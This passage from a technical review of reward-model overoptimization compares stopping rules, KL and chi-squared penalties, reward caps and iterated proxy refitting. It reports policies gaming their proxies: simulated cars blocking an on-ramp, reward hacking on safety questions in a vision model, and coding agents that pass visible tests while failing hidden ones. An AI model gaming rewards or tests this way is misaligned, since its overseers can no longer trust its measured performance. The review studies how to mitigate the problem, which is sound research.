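The distance between the old and new parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison between optimizers depends on the norm used. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Muon's total change was three times as large as AdamW's by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It was about half as large as AdamW's by the operator norm, which measures the largest effect of the change in any one direction.

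Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, so they measured drift and forgetting, not overoptimization. For all four starting models, the gradient optimizer that diverged less at its best learning rate also kept more of the model's other abilities on average, although the differences were small relative to the noise. This suggests that divergence is a better basis than steps for comparing gradient optimizers, but it doesn't establish that true performance would peak at the same divergence with both.

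The coefficient that sets the strength of a KL constraint is no easier to reuse. When Rafailov and colleagues gave three direct alignment algorithms the same coefficients, IPO generally ended at a lower divergence than DPO or SLiC, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is wide enough. The 1-billion-parameter policies also reached much higher divergences than larger ones under the same constraints.

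### Larger and more capable policies

Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a larger policy might find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy had a lower divergence after the same number of steps, so a divergence budget would have carried over between the two sizes better than a step count. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations that both policies learned from before optimization, without putting more pressure on the reward model.

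Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable policies ended with a lower true reward on five of the nine flawed proxies they tested, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. They trained the policies in four simulated settings (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game). For each proxy, they varied the number of parameters in the policy's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

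One of the sudden drops occurred in the traffic simulation described earlier, with average speed as the proxy. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but those above a certain size blocked the on-ramp.

These findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared the divergence at which each policy's true performance peaked, whereas Pan and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, with no limit on divergence. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could therefore have gone further past a similar peak. The starting points also differed. Gao and colleagues' two language models could already write fluent answers of many kinds, including the bad ones that a reward model overrates. Pan and colleagues' networks had to learn their behaviour from the proxy, and the small ones may never have found the exploit.

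Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested more policy sizes than Gao and colleagues. They trained language models to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter AI judge to choose the better story in each pair. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold score. They tried two kinds of training judge, one that gave only a verdict and one that wrote out its reasoning first.

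| Policy size (parameters) | Approximate peak with the reasoning judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of the 460 steps |
| 4 billion | Step 320 |
| 8 billion | Step 130 |

A step count tuned on the 4-billion-parameter policy would have stopped the largest policy 190 steps too late. This pattern did not appear with the verdict-only judge, where larger policies scored higher and the largest was still near its best at step 450. How well a step count carries over to a different policy can therefore depend on the proxy.

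The early peak doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because the larger policy may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues could not settle this because their records of divergence were incomplete and partly smoothed. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same model family as the training judges, so some of the continued improvement with the verdict-only judge could reflect preferences the two judges share.

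Other results favour larger policies. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated first. They suggest that it relied more on answer length, a simple feature that is easy to over-optimize. An answer's length alone predicted the change in its probability during training much better for this policy than for the larger ones.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. With one reward design, the rate of reward hacking on safety questions fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 19.1% with 8 billion, but only to 18.3% with 32 billion.

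*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar trend among coding agents. Nearly all the models passed most of the tests they could see, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. Even the strongest models had some gap between the two scores.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites results in both directions. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the proxies. A more capable policy is better both at doing the task and at exploiting the proxy, and what it learns depends on which gets more proxy reward. Working software passes the visible tests, so a policy that programs well has less need to cheat. In the traffic simulation, even a perfect merge slows other cars down, so blocking the ramp gets more proxy reward than merging well. Capability also helped in Pan and colleagues' Atari experiment, where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving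 without shooting. Larger networks usually survived longer and also scored more points, the true objective.

### Other measures of optimization strength

Since steps and divergence both depend on the optimizer, a team might stop at a fixed proxy score instead. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. But early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, and its gold score later peaked higher. A proxy score limit tuned on best-of-n could therefore stop reinforcement learning too soon.

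Policies with equal proxy scores can also differ greatly in true performance. When Pan and colleagues let the simulated cars control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In *SpecBench*, more capable policies had similar proxy scores but better true performance. So at the same proxy score, a more capable policy may exploit the proxy more or less than a weaker one does. A proxy-score limit also has to be reset for every new reward model, because different models score on different scales.

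The chi-squared divergence used by Laidlaw and colleagues is far more sensitive to rare outputs than KL divergence. It averages (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs, without taking a logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, so a limit on the chi-squared divergence would catch the change immediately.

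This sensitivity doesn't make the limit the same for every optimizer. For best-of-n with no repeated outputs, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For exponential tilting of a normally distributed proxy score, it is e^(2K) − 1, where K is the KL divergence. The table compares the two methods at the same KL divergence and then at the same chi-squared divergence.

| Policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Rise in proxy score (standard deviations) |
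|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-43 | 2.8 nats | 21 | 2.2 |
| Exponential tilting | 2.8 nats | about 260 | 2.4 |
| Exponential tilting | 1.5 nats | 21 | 1.8 |

Two policies with the same KL divergence and similar proxy scores can therefore differ twelvefold in chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit tuned on best-of-n would stop the tilted policy at about half the KL divergence that best-of-n reaches.

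In tasks with many steps, the measured divergence also depends on whether the team compares the policies' actions or the situations those actions lead to. Suppose a trip involves 1,000 driving decisions. At the first junction, the reference policy turns left 10% of the time and the new policy always does. After that, the new policy copies the reference policy. Averaged over all the decisions, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.0023 nats. But the new policy spends nearly the whole trip on roads that the reference policy uses on one trip in ten, so the divergence between their occupancy measures (how often each policy is in each situation) is about 2.3 nats.

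Laidlaw and colleagues tested these measures as training penalties in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training. Penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures led to better true performance than penalizing the divergence between actions. The chi-squared version tended to be less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version, so a roughly chosen setting may do less harm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes a chi-squared penalty for preference optimization.

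These experiments varied the penalty but not the optimizer, so they don't show that one numerical limit would suit several optimizers. The occupancy divergence is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to tell the two policies' states apart, and its errors affect the estimate.

### What to recalibrate

If only the gradient optimizer or the learning rate changes, a team can convert an old step count to the new run without new measurements of the true objective. For example, if the old run reached its divergence budget at step 200, the new run has twice the old run's divergence at step 50, and divergence grows with the square of the number of steps in both, then the new run will reach the budget at 200/√2, or about step 141. Measuring divergence throughout the run and stopping at the budget is safer, because a KL penalty or a changing learning rate alters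 how divergence grows. Both methods rely on the assumption that true performance still peaks at the same divergence, so the team should check the true objective on a few checkpoints around that point.

Switching between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, or between alignment algorithms, requires a new budget based on measurements of the true objective. The old budget can still suggest where to start measuring. When moving from reinforcement learning to best-of-n, the first check should come well below the old budget, because best-of-n peaks earlier and loses its gains faster. When moving from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, the old budget is a cautious point for the first check.

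For a larger policy, the team has to measure divergence from that policy's own starting version and start checking early. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the largest policy peaked after about 40% as many steps as the next largest. Sudden changes like the blocked ramp are harder to plan for because they don't appear in the results from smaller policies. Reading or watching a sample of the new policy's behaviour at each check could reveal such a change before there are enough measurements to detect a fall in the average.

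A team that can compute the angle-based rule from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* can avoid most of this work, because the rule's bound on the proxy's error doesn't depend on the optimizer.

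## Is stopping better than a penalty or fresh data?

Early stopping only chooses among the versions of the policy that a training run produces, without changing the proxy or the training method. A team could instead change what the optimizer maximizes by adding a penalty or constraint, or correct the proxy with new data.

### Stopping and the KL penalty

The usual penalty in language-model training is proportional to the KL divergence. The optimizer maximizes the average of

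proxy score − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β sets the penalty's strength. Further gains in proxy score cost more and more divergence, so training settles where the two balance. A smaller β lets the policy settle further from the reference policy.

Gao and colleagues tried several values of β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so a team that used proxy scores to compare a penalized run with an unpenalized one at equal divergence would wrongly prefer the penalized run. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so they compare its effect to early stopping.

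They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also has a built-in penalty on moving far from a recent version of the policy in each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the reference policy. This built-in penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

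Later results are consistent with a KL penalty being no better than stopping, but they don't settle the question. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, stopping when outputs became unusual did better than training with a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with nine strengths of KL penalty, using a larger reward model as the true objective. Only two of the nine beat the reference policy. Even at the best strength, one of the five runs ended with a policy that won just 12% of comparisons against the reference policy. Without any penalty, the true reward fell much further, from 16.4 to 9.2, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test stopping an unpenalized run at its peak.

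A penalty can lead to policies that an unpenalized run never visits, but these need not be better. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, steepest ascent stopped at the boundary has a true return of 8.9, while the best KL-penalized policy reaches only 8.4. KL-penalized policies never eliminate the worthless answer C, and by the time C is rare they favour A too heavily over the better answer B. With a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, the best policy in this example is the same as the one reached by stopping.

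### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies' occupancy measures. Their objective is

proxy return − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. The formula comes from the bound on the true gain given earlier, which has a short proof:

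1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The quantity "proxy reward − r × true reward" then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
3. The proxy gain minus r times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

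For example, let r be 0.8 and the proxy gain be one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy.

The reference policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that truly maximizes the penalized objective can never be worse than the reference policy, provided r is correct. But the theory does not guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

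They also prove that no penalty on the policies' action probabilities, however strong, can give this protection in general. The distinction between actions and occupancy measures disappears for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answers don't affect which prompt comes next.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

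| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

On traffic and glucose, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 16%, and a KL penalty on occupancy did slightly better (−10.24).

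These results depend on measuring the true reward to find the right strength. In all three environments, the best strength was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which is the value the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.98. A team might try that value first, but the margin for error can be small. In the traffic simulation, halving the best strength made some runs fail badly, and quartering it reduced the median reward to −54.

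The language-model experiment was less sensitive to the penalty strength. Five of the nine chi-squared strengths beat the reference policy, and they spanned a factor of 100. The two KL strengths that beat it differed by a factor of about three.

### Capping each reward separately

Early stopping is awkward when the proxy is a sum of several rewards that stop being useful at different times. Suppose a reward for politeness stops being useful at step 100 and one for accuracy at step 300. Stopping at step 100 gives up further improvements in accuracy, while stopping at step 300 leaves the policy overoptimized for politeness.

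*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead caps each reward at its proxy point, the value at which the reward stops being useful. The most successful version of the method looks for the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that bring every reward exactly to its proxy point. Training raises a reward's weight while the reward is below its proxy point and lowers the weight while the reward is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down.

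The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of six other automatic measures of wording and diversity served as the true objective.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the proxy points, five on each reward alone, with repeated measurements of the true objective. They fitted a surface to the results and used its highest point to set the caps. Because the two rewards are correlated, these joint caps differed from the ones found for each reward separately. The joint caps worked better.

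With these caps, the method outperformed ordinary training with fixed weights and a KL penalty, although the fixed weights had also been chosen from ten runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. But setting the caps 10% too high led to overoptimization, and setting them 10% too low made performance level off too early. A version that maximized both rewards up to their caps, instead of minimizing divergence, did worse, probably because its weights oscillated.

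Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the caps within a single run. They trained the policy to reach one pair of caps, measured the true objective, and used the result to propose another pair. The search performed well and took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. However, the range of achievable caps was narrow, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

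The experiment gives little evidence of how often caps are needed, because the researchers chose a true objective that both rewards would eventually harm. It also had only two rewards, and each additional one would make the surface harder to fit.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model. To find the cap, the researchers trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their scores against those from a gold model. With only one reward, minimizing divergence at a fixed proxy score ideally gives the same policy as a KL penalty of some strength. If Gao and colleagues' result holds, the cap would do no better than stopping at the same divergence. The cap's advantage is that training can continue without passing it.

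### Collecting new data and refitting the proxy

A penalty or a stopping rule limits how far the policy can exploit the proxy's errors, but the errors remain. To remove them, a team can stop training the policy, collect comparisons of its current outputs, retrain the reward model and resume. ME-TRPO and MBPO similarly retrain learned dynamics models on new data collected with the current policy.

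Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much this helps over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy, and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty.

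In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats, despite the penalty. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every version tested.

Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. By the fourth round, the proxy had four times as much data as in the first, so part of the benefit could come from quantity alone. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first proxy had, so it mattered that the comparisons came from an already optimized policy.

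Collecting more data helps more than training longer on old data. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on the same comparisons four times over, the gold score after optimization did not change, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a very small batch may achieve little on its own.

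The policy's starting point in each round also matters. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original reference policy and optimized it against the improved proxy. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had made its outputs less varied, so further training had fewer different outputs to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier and later weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

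A better proxy therefore doesn't undo the damage to a policy. A team that wants to keep its progress between rounds has to stop each round early, as Wolf and colleagues also conclude. Restarting from the reference policy makes the stopping point matter less, but it discards the previous round's optimization. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, so their results don't show how well repair would work with early stopping.

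The gold model in this experiment is the true objective by definition, so its labels are always right. Human or AI judges can make the same mistake in every round, and a proxy retrained on their labels then learns to repeat it. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in this way and end up with the same blind spots.

### Which to use

Stopping is the natural choice when a team can check the true objective a few times but can't do many training runs. One run supplies checkpoints at every divergence along its path, while each new penalty strength requires another run. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, testing nine strengths with five random seeds took 45 runs for each type of penalty. The team can also apply stopping to a finished run if it saved the checkpoints.

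A penalty is worth the effort of tuning when no checkpoint on the ordinary path is good enough. This is most likely in tasks with many steps, where a small change in behaviour can lead to states in which the proxy is badly wrong. Caps suit a proxy with a few separate rewards, provided the team can measure the true objective often enough to find where to set them. Either method also holds the policy in place once training settles, so the exact stopping time matters less. But if the penalty or cap is set wrongly, the policy settles in the wrong place, and the team can detect this only by measuring the true objective.

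When even the best checkpoint is disappointing, the proxy has to improve. Conservative surrogates need no new measurements, but they may underrate better designs. New comparisons can correct the proxy whether it rates designs too high or too low, but they are the most expensive remedy because every round needs new labels and another training run.

A team that can't obtain any true measurements can't tune a penalty, find a cap or refit the proxy. It could still stop at a point computed from an assumed bound on the proxy's error, but Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping this cautiously can lose a large part of the true reward.
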